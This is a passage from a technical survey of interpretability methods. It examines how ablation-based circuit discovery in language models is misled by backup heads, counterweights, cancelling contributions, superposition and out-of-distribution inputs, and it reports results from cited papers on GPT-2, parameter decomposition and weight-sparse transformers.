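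The paper proves that a whole class of scores can fail to identify a backup. The class contains every score computed from three facts about one component in the intact network: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating it alone. Let q be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are absent. Let b and n be two other components, both with activation 1, and suppose the output is

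y = q + (1 − q)b.

When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so the derivative with respect to b, 1 − q, is 0 and ablating b has no effect. The component n doesn't appear in the formula, so its derivative and ablation effect are also 0. Any score computed from these facts must rate b and n equally. But once the main components are removed, y = b, so ablating b lowers the output by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

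The proof assumes a perfectly dormant backup and covers only scores that treat each component in isolation, so the intact network may still contain evidence of backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the main name movers. This ranking requires no ablation and identified the backups almost as well as their own method did.

### Comparing effects before and after a removal

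Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to supply a set P of main components. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u with P present and again with P removed. The score is the size of the second effect minus the size of the first. A backup should score highly because its effect grows when P is removed, while a head that is equally important in both conditions scores about zero.

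Size here means the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its original probability. This measure ignores equal shifts in every logit, which wouldn't change the probabilities.

A second theorem relates the comparison to interaction terms. The effect of u after removing P is L(P and u) − L(P). If we write both losses as sums of interaction terms, every term without u appears in both and cancels. Subtracting u's original effect leaves all the terms that contain u and at least one member of P. With three components in P there are seven such terms, and one comparison measures only their total, in which terms of opposite sign may cancel. In the pair y = max(a, b), if P contains only a, removing it raises the effect of b from 0 to 1, and this increase equals I(a, b).

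On the indirect-object task, the method achieved an AUC of 0.941 for the eight known backups, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best existing attribution score from the intact network had an AUC of 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting the effects before it, gave 0.758. Despite the method's higher AUC, only four of its top eight heads were known backups.

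The result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does. The researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and effect on the output. With these groups as P, the average AUC fell to about 0.40.

Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads partly by how they reacted to the loss of the name movers, so a method based on the same reaction has an advantage when tested against their list. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five heads from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Their method's AUC on this list was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

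They then tested whether the new heads completed the circuit. They measured incompleteness as the absolute difference between the average effect of removing the name movers from the circuit and the average effect of removing them from the full model. A circuit without the backups scored 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

This improvement is weaker evidence than the AUC that the method found the right heads, because the ranking based only on effects after the removal reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, with just one known backup among its eight heads. Another test removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the known backups. The resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99 per prompt, compared with 1.24 for random selections. The 0.99 difference is large relative to the 1.30 by which removing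 the known heads lowered the margin, although the paper calls it a close match.

Evidence from other settings is also mixed. In eight other language models, the method's selections did more damage than random ones when removed together with the main induction heads, but the best existing attribution score did slightly better than the method when averaged over model families. In 11 of 12 tests on GPT-2 small, the method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of how much each head contributed to repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

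### Was the backup already at work?

The direct contributions in Gong and colleagues' experiment suggest that more happens than a dormant backup starting to work when something else fails.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups contributed 1.11 more after the removal. Holding them at their original outputs reduced the remaining margin by a further 0.57, so this increase has a real effect. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, 1.16. Before the removal, those heads had on balance reduced the margin in favor of the right name, and much of the apparent compensation came from that reduction disappearing.

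Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. A simple case is

y = a + r, with r = −a/2 and a = 1.

The component a contributes 1 directly and r subtracts half of a, so the output is 0.5. If we set a to 0, r also becomes 0 and so does the output. Removing a lowers the output by only 0.5 rather than 1, so the definition above gives a self-repair of 0.5. This happens even though the network has no spare copy of a, because removing a also removes the 0.5 that r subtracted.

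A single ablation can't easily distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so the researchers varied a component's value gradually. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a(x′) its activation on the partner, m their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). A dose λ sets the neuron to

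a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, at 0 it takes the midpoint, and at −1 it takes its value on the partner statement. Every replacement value corresponds to some λ, usually one that nobody chose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the original statement and 1 on its partner, so the midpoint m is 3 and the difference Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero then corresponds to λ = −1.5, which goes past its value on the partner statement. For another pair of statements, zero can correspond to a different λ. This may explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found between words.

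The paper then measures the contribution E of units further along the network, such as single neurons. To find E, it replaces a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core is at the same dose, and records how much the margin for the correct verdict falls. The proposed law is affine:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ describes how a unit's contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is the unit's contribution when that signal is absent. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For one neuron in the model Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. These values imply that the neuron lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 at the midpoint and by 0.63 when the core takes its partner values. The change from 2.95 to 0.63 makes up for 2.32 of the lost margin, although the neuron never supports the correct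 verdict.

Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of responses, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model.

### What a straight line can settle

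The law holds only over a narrow range. Responses level off beyond λ = −1, and zero ablation often falls outside the tested interval. The held-out doses lay between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well. They tested one task at one word position and chose units whose output weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

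A straight line with a negative slope is also compatible with redundancy. Return to y = max(a, b), and suppose that both components are 1 on one input and 0 on its partner. At dose λ, a is ½ + λ/2. Replacing b with its partner value then lowers the output from 1 to a, so

E(λ) = ½ − ½λ.

This is an exact affine law, but b's contribution to the answer is never negative. It is 0 in the intact network, ½ at the midpoint and 1 when a has been fully swapped.

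The two explanations differ on the partner input, where the correct output is 0. Replacing b with 1 there does more harm the closer a is to 0, which gives the opposite slope. A plain backup pair therefore has a different slope for each class of input, but the researchers fitted one slope to true and false statements together. When they fitted the classes separately, the two sets of slopes had a rank correlation of 0.83. This agreement is better evidence against plain backups than the straightness of the lines.

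A neuron can oppose the core's signal without opposing the answer. According to the fitted lines, 41 of the 52 counterweights lower the margin in the intact models, and 11 don't. For one Mistral neuron, own is 0.095 and γ is −0.093, so it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 when the core is fully swapped. Swapping this neuron alone would make it seem irrelevant. It fits Gong and colleagues' description of a dormant backup and Ahmad and colleagues' description of a counterweight equally well.

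The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that all self-repair has this one mechanism. Rescaling the running sum is a separate mechanism. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but they swapped values instead of deleting components, and they say the check doesn't apply to deletion.

### A search that found no backup

Some circuits may have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, a word like "engineer" fits best after "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" is more likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used a refinement of edge attribution patching to find circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in four models, including GPT-2 small.

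They then removed each circuit's connections and searched the rest of the network for another circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means the output is the same as for the contrasting sentence, and 1 means the original preference is fully restored. The best new circuit in any model reached a faithfulness of only 0.0004. When they removed just the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuits reached between 0.016 and 0.056.

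The second search adds little to the earlier ablation, which overwrote those 20 connections and left everything else intact. The models' faithfulness was already between 0.014 and 0.056 in that ablation, and any backup able to restore the preference by itself would have done so. The finding is specific to these connections, because no other group of 20 that the researchers tried reduced faithfulness below 0.58.

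There are two reasons why redundancy might still exist. First, the connection from the input to the first block of neurons was among the most important. If two redundant paths both depend on an early connection like this one, cutting it disables both, just as removing the common source of a and b would make max(a, b) fail. Second, the ablation replaced the removed values with values from the contrasting sentence, which favour the opposite kind of noun. A backup would have had to supply the missing information and also outweigh this false information.

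Punzo and colleagues say they haven't ruled out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that a different objective or dataset would reveal. Their result is evidence against a compact backup that the same search could have found.

### Which claims redundancy undermines

Suppose a and b both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the circuit keeps only b.

| Query | Original, y = max(a, b) | Circuit, y = b |
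|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest output for x in [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 0.4 with b set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 0.4 with b set to 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The circuit is exactly sound for ordinary outputs, although it leaves out a component that could produce them by itself. Redundancy does not make a circuit unsound for these queries, but it makes testing removals one at a time a bad way to choose a circuit, since those tests would also permit the empty circuit, which outputs 0. Running the circuit with all discarded components ablated together exposes that mistake. The proofs over regions of inputs described earlier avoid it because they also test the joint removal.

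In the last row, the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test. A paper might correctly report that b is necessary within the circuit, since removing it there destroys the output, but would be wrong to conclude that the original network needs b. The small effect of removing a doesn't prove that a is irrelevant either, because the output depends entirely on a once b is gone. Claims that a component is necessary therefore have to specify which other components are present.

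Backups matter when using a circuit to plan an edit. Deleting the three main name movers from GPT-2 small to stop it choosing the right name would leave 89% of the margin in place. Deleting the eight known backups as well would still leave about half. Including the backups in the circuit gives better predictions of such edits' effects but makes the explanation longer. The reliable test is still to make the edit and run the whole network.

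Counterweights call for a different correction. In y = a + r, removing a lowers the output by 0.5, while a's direct contribution is 1. Both numbers are correct, but the first does not measure how much a adds while the network is intact. Unlike with a spare copy, leaving the counterweight out of the circuit changes ordinary outputs. The circuit y = a gives 1 where the network gives 0.5, and removing r alone reveals the difference.

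## Computation spread over many small or cancelling contributions

Discarding can fail even when no component backs up another and every component's effect simply adds to the rest.

### A thousand small contributions

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and its margin in favour of the first is the sum of 1,001 contributions. One component contributes −1 and each of the other 1,000 contributes +0.003:

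margin = −1 + 1,000 × 0.003 = +2.

Ablating one of the small contributors lowers the margin only from 2 to 1.997. When components are tested one at a time, each small contributor therefore looks irrelevant, and only the component that opposes the network's answer looks important. Ablating all the small contributors together lowers the margin to −1, which reverses the answer.

Testing each removal on the already pruned network, as ACDC does, doesn't help here. If the search allows any removal that changes the margin by less than 0.01, it will remove all 1,000 components, because each removal changes the margin by only 0.003. Running the finished circuit on this input reveals the mistake.

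The condition for a safe removal follows from the sum. Let m be the original margin, D the set of discarded components, and eᵢ the amount by which ablating component i lowers the margin. If the effects add exactly, the simplified model's margin is

m − Σ eᵢ, summed over D,

and the answer stays the same as long as Σ eᵢ < m. In the example, we can discard 666 of the small components, which lowers the margin by 1.998, but not 667. With more than two possible answers, the condition has to hold against every rival and not only against the original runner-up. It also has to hold on each input separately, since a large average margin doesn't protect an input with a small one.

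If we know only that no component's effect is larger than s, we can safely discard n components when n × s is less than the margin m. For 1,000 components and a margin of 2, each effect would have to be below 0.002. If the simplified model has to reproduce the margin itself to within 0.1, we can discard only 33 of the small components.

This limit assumes the worst case, in which all the effects point the same way. If each of the 1,000 contributions were equally likely to be +0.003 or −0.003, independently of the others, their sum would typically be about

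√1,000 × 0.003 ≈ 0.1,

compared with 3 when they are aligned. Discarding them would then almost never reverse a margin of 2. But the estimate depends heavily on independence. If the signs had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, the typical sum would be about 0.95. Training also gives a reason to expect alignment, because it adjusts all the weights to favour the right answers.

### Choosing which cancellations to break

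As with the cancelling neurons described earlier, a search that removes one component at a time keeps both components of a pair when they contribute +5 and −5. A search over arbitrary subsets has a different weakness, because it can keep one and discard the other.

Suppose five components contribute 2, 3, −3, 1 and −1 to the margin on one input. On another input, the contributions of 3 and −3 double to 6 and −6, and the rest stay the same.

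| Components kept | Margin on the first input | Margin on the second input |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | 6 | 9 |

The circuit of 3 and −1 matches the network exactly on the first input, although in the full network both components cancel against others. The match is a coincidence, since the circuit and the network disagree on the second input. If the search scores circuits by margin instead of agreement with the network, the circuit in the bottom row will score higher, because it triples the network's margin by dropping the two components that lower it. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets, so a search over a large network has many ways to reach whatever output it scores highly.

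There is evidence that this happens in language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided a small model's weights into about 10,000 active pieces and searched for circuits, the few pieces that predict a particular next word. When the search tested only one ablation, with all the discarded pieces reduced together, the circuits were often much more accurate than the full model, at close to 100%. Discarding pieces that support other words would have this effect. Pruning experiments on weight-sparse models, described in the next section, raise the same concern.

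### More features than neurons

In the examples so far, each component makes one contribution. Under superposition, a single neuron contributes to several features, and a network can compute more functions than it has neurons.

A small network can detect which of three pairs of bits is fully on, using only two hidden neurons. Let the pairs be (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and (a₃, b₃), and suppose that only one pair at a time contains any 1s. The hidden neurons are

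p = ReLU(a₁ + b₁ + a₃ + b₃ − 1),
q = ReLU(a₂ + b₂ + a₃ + b₃ − 1),

and the outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(p − q),  y₂ = ReLU(q − p),  y₃ = ReLU(p + q − 1).

| Pair with both bits on | p and q | y₁, y₂, y₃ | y₁, y₂, y₃ with q set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Setting q to 0 leaves the first detector intact, disables the second, and makes the network misclassify pair 3 as pair 1. No other constant would fix this, because p is 1 for both pairs and only q distinguishes them. So q has no simple role on its own. A researcher who studied only inputs with pair 1 on could discard q without error, but the resulting circuit would be wrong about the other pairs.

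We can remove the detector for pair 3 by deleting the weights from a₃ and b₃ to both neurons. Pairs 1 and 2 still produce the right outputs, and pair 3 produces no output. The natural unit in this network is a group of weights spanning two neurons.

The network also depends on sparse activity. If pairs 1 and 2 are both on, p and q are both 1 and the network outputs pair 3. Larger networks of this kind usually tolerate some overlap, but the functions not in use add a little interference to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical construction in which layers of 21 neurons hold 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time.

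### Are neurons and attention heads the right units?

Their language model, which has 67 million parameters and four layers of six attention heads, also spreads some computations across heads. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous word, so researchers would usually call it a previous-token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent words. Queries and keys together determine where a head attends, and Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights that each span several heads. This query piece was the only one in the layer whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent words. Removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated this attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Someone who ablated only the previous-token head would therefore miss part of the behaviour.

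Neurons may still be good units for explaining some behaviours. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers adopted it largely because they thought neurons were too entangled to use directly.

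The result comes from two changes in method. Earlier comparisons used the output of a block of neurons, after a weight matrix has mixed the individual activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap. In another task, where the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, they found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as finding the state, and could change the answer by adjusting those neurons.

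This is good evidence that superposition doesn't always make neuron circuits large. It doesn't show that each neuron in such a circuit has only one role, because the test covers one task at a time. In the network with p and q, a task that used only pair 2 would need just one neuron, q, even though q also helps to detect pair 3. Nor can the agreement test rule out that some of the discarded neurons have effects that cancel, because it replaces them all with their averages at once.

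### Proofs that account for what the explanation leaves out

A proof of a model's accuracy must account for the discarded parts, however small they are. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

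The explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. On average, a model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it. Other parts of the computation, which depend on the order of the numbers or carry the last number directly to the output, seem to matter very little. Setting the order-dependent part of the attention scores to zero left average accuracy at 99.93%.

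That ablation tests only one replacement value, whereas a proof has to cover everything the unexplained parts might do. The proof therefore gives those parts the values that would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. Under the earlier condition, a sequence counts as correct only if the worst total effect of the unexplained parts is smaller than the margin from the explained parts. The explanation is an algorithm that always outputs the largest number, so the proven accuracy is also a lower bound on how often the model and the algorithm agree across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences.

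A proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the model's weights. The researchers measure its length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
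| Bound parts of the computation separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction for shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same as the 70.2% proof, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is over four million times shorter than one that runs every sequence, and it loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so the model's behaviour on a few simpler sequences limits what it can do on a mixed one. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses a further 25 points. The bound on attention scores that needs the least computation saves almost nothing more at this size, but this part of the calculation would grow more slowly in a larger model.

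### Why the unexplained remainder makes short proofs loose

The correction for shared variation raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% by accounting for contributions that cancel. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to a margin and another contributes −y plus an error of at most 0.1, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is never below −0.1. If the proof finds the minimum of each part separately, it uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and gets −10.1. Moving the predictable −y from the second part to the first makes the two terms cancel before the proof takes any minimum, so the bound becomes −0.1.

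This works only for structure that someone has noticed. After the researchers remove what they understand from a weight matrix, the remainder looks like noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four such matrices. The product is very nearly a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next-largest one, so the product's true remainder is small. But when the researchers simplify each matrix before multiplying, they have to assume that the four remainders combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful.

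This can happen because a sum of terms with random signs is typically much smaller than the same sum with aligned signs. Suppose the entries of four matrices all have the same size and independent random signs, and each of the three multiplications sums over 32 terms, as in these models. Each entry of the final product is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 terms of equal size. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign, and the entry is about 180 times its typical size, which is the square root of the number of terms times the size of one term.

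A part that hardly affects the model can still make a proof about its accuracy nearly useless if the error from approximating that part is bounded loosely. The direct path from the last number to the output contributes negligibly to performance, but when the researchers approximated it by its largest pattern and bounded the rest in the simplest way, the accuracy they could prove fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better bound on the same remainder raised it to 63.3%.

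A low proven accuracy is not good evidence that an explanation is wrong, because it may just mean that nobody has found a short proof that the remainder is harmless. Comparisons between models are more informative. For one kind of short proof, the bound was tighter in models whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern, though this accounted for only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations and cites later work on them by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Gross and colleagues worked only with very simple transformers. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases.

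### Training units that can be removed in any combination

Parameter decomposition, which researchers introduced in 2025, takes a different approach to small and cancelling parts. It trains the units themselves so that, on each input, any combination of the unused ones can go without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made an earlier version of the method cheaper and more reliable by splitting each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

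W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, V_c, and writes its result along another, U_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. This is useful in the network with p and q, whose first weight matrix has only two rows, one per neuron, but divides into three pieces. One reads a₁ + b₁ and writes to p, another reads a₂ + b₂ and writes to q, and the third reads a₃ + b₃ and writes to both. When pair 3 is on, the first two pieces read 0, so we can remove either or both.

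A separate trained function assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The aim is for the output to remain the same for every possible choice of all the r's. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importance values, which pushes the pieces towards a form in which few are needed at once.

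This rules out hidden cancellations. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5 and both have g = 0, choosing r = 1 for one and r = 0 for the other changes the output by 5. Training then has to raise their importance or find pieces that combine the two effects. Training can also combine small effects. If the 1,000 contributions of +0.003 come from neurons in one layer, a single piece of the next weight matrix can take them all as input and contribute +3.

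The 2025 method chooses each r at random because there are too many combinations to test. In toy models with known mechanisms, including models of superposition, it recovered the correct pieces. But random sampling can miss the combinations that change the output most. If the 1,000 small contributors were separate pieces with g = 0, random values of r would remove about half of their total effect and leave a margin close to 0.5. The answer would stay the same in nearly every test, even though removing all the pieces would reverse it.

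The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also uses an optimiser to look for the values of r that change the output most. It penalises pieces that are important too often, to discourage pieces that combine unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robustness to arbitrary combinations also allows explanations of single inputs to be put together. Without it, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for each training example that produces the right output on that example and is switched off on all other inputs. Such a decomposition would fit the training data perfectly without explaining how the network works. If the unused pieces can't interfere, the pieces needed for two different inputs can be active together and still give the right output on both.

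### Six pieces or 150

In the 67-million-parameter model, the method used an average of 205 pieces per word position, about 2% of the roughly 10,000 active pieces. Allowing the method eight times as many pieces barely changed how many it used, which suggests that this number depends on the model and not on the limit.

The reconstruction is far from exact. The original model's average prediction loss was 2.71, and all the pieces together gave 2.72. Partly removing the unimportant pieces at random raised the loss to 2.84. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

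The prompt "The princess lost" gives the clearest comparison with ordinary circuit discovery. The model continues it with "her" with probability 0.586. The researchers searched twice for the pieces responsible. The first search tested only a fixed reduction of the discarded pieces, and the second also tested random and adversarial reductions.

| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
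| Fixed reduction of the discarded pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random reduction | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial reduction | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form an appealing explanation. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But according to the researchers, they fail to suppress other parts of the computation that would favour different words. The 150-piece circuit withstands the adversary much better, but it was optimised to predict the word and doesn't reproduce the model's probabilities. In the other two tests, it makes "her" almost certain, while the original model gives it a probability of 0.586.

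For another prompt, "< u , v", ablation in the full model provides evidence that doesn't depend on an adversary. The model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547, and ablating the relevant attention output pieces in its second layer lowers this to 0.015. Yet in a circuit of 158 pieces for the same prediction, removing those pieces left the probability at almost 1 when the other discarded pieces stayed at their fixed reduction. A researcher using that test would have discarded a part of the computation that the full model relies on. With adversarial reduction, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

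### How much robustness to require

The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The researchers measured KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore changes the output drastically.

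Some of this fragility may be unavoidable in a network with superposition. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add +0.003 or −0.003 of interference, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1 in size, which does little harm, but an adversary can remove all the negative ones and leave about +1.5. If the output had to stay nearly the same under every such removal, the method would have to count all 1,000 circuits as important, although the network hardly uses them on that input. Compact proofs become loose because they too must allow for the worst combination of normally harmless errors.

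To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so it can't adapt to the noise in each one. This rule does little for a circuit found on a single prompt, so the six-piece circuit may have collapsed partly because of noise in that prompt, as well as because parts of the computation were missing.

They don't know how robust an explanation needs to be, and suggest judging it by the ablations people intend to perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology could remove the pieces important for biology and check that the model's behavior on other texts is unaffected. This requirement is weaker than soundness under every combination of ablations, and it has to be checked again for each new edit.

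## Simplified models that match where tested and differ elsewhere

A circuit can pass every ablation test that researchers run and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Researchers usually draw test inputs from the same source as the data used to produce the explanation, and assume that agreement with the original network on these inputs extends to every query in the stated set. They can check this assumption by building a simplified model from one kind of input and running it on another kind that the original network also handles well.

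### Brackets in unfamiliar patterns

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied simplified versions of small transformers that had learned to match brackets. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The training strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Each network had two layers, each with one attention head. The first layer appeared to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

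An attention head scores each position so far by comparing its key with a query computed at the current position, and gives more attention to positions with higher scores. The researchers simplified the second layer's head in several ways. One version kept only the few directions along which keys and queries varied most on 1,000 training strings. Another replaced each key and query with the nearest of a limited set of typical values. A third, one-hot attention, is built without data and gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

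| Test strings | Original network | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | All correct | Nearly always the same prediction | Close match |
| New patterns | Nearly all correct | Much weaker match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Weaker match than on familiar patterns | Slightly more accurate than the original |

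Even with eight dimensions, the simplified head did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The strongest directions seem to encode coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Suppose each key held two numbers, one that is 10 at odd depths and −10 at even depths, and another that ranges from −1 to 1 and differs between odd depths. The first accounts for more than 99% of the variance, so a method that ranks directions by variance discards the second. This does no harm when only one bracket at an odd depth and one at an even depth compete for attention, but only the discarded number can separate brackets at depths 9 and 11.

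One-hot attention makes the opposite error. On deep strings, the original head could give the right bracket more attention than any other and still spread too much over the rest. If "(" receives 40% of the attention and two "[" brackets receive 30% each, the network may predict "]", because "[" has 60% in total. One-hot attention puts all the attention on "(" and correctly predicts ")". Using it to forecast the network's accuracy on deep strings would therefore give too high an estimate. An unrepresentative sample can't be the cause, because one-hot attention isn't fitted to any sample. Testing on new patterns wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the two models matched there.

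Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were absent from training. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in a function. When it kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the new languages, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the correct bracket.

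### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits might be easier to identify if each neuron had only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models of this kind, trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, all but about one in 1,000 weights were held at zero during training. To find a circuit, the researchers gave a switch to each node, which could be a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the running sum. They then used gradient descent to set the switches, minimising a combination of the error on one task and the number of nodes kept.

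The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% (e^(−0.15)) for the right answer. At any given loss, the circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model of similar ability. One of them uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end.

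Another circuit classifies a list as nested or flat by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. If this is how the model works, it should misclassify long nested lists as flat, because two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2 but two among 100 give only 0.02. The unpruned model did make this error. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the reverse error. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable. These predictions concern inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, so their success is good evidence for the explanation.

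The search rewards nodes that solve the task, whether or not the pruned model's answers match the original's. After choosing the nodes, the researchers also rescaled and shifted the final scores to improve the pruned model's probabilities, and they write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### A circuit for a task the model never learned

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the method on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as in the original work, but several tests suggested the circuits didn't match the models they came from.

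In one task, the model had to continue phrases like "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the gender of the first name. The search for a circuit used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed on them by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

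| Names in the sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her |
| Leo, Samuel | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | him |

One model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. The researcher ran the search on this model 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences because they had learned the second rule. Tests on the original kind of sentence could not have revealed this.

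### Finding a circuit and constructing one

A search finds a circuit when it identifies components that already produce the behaviour together in the full network. It can also construct a circuit by combining components in a way the full network never uses, which must have happened in the nonsense task.

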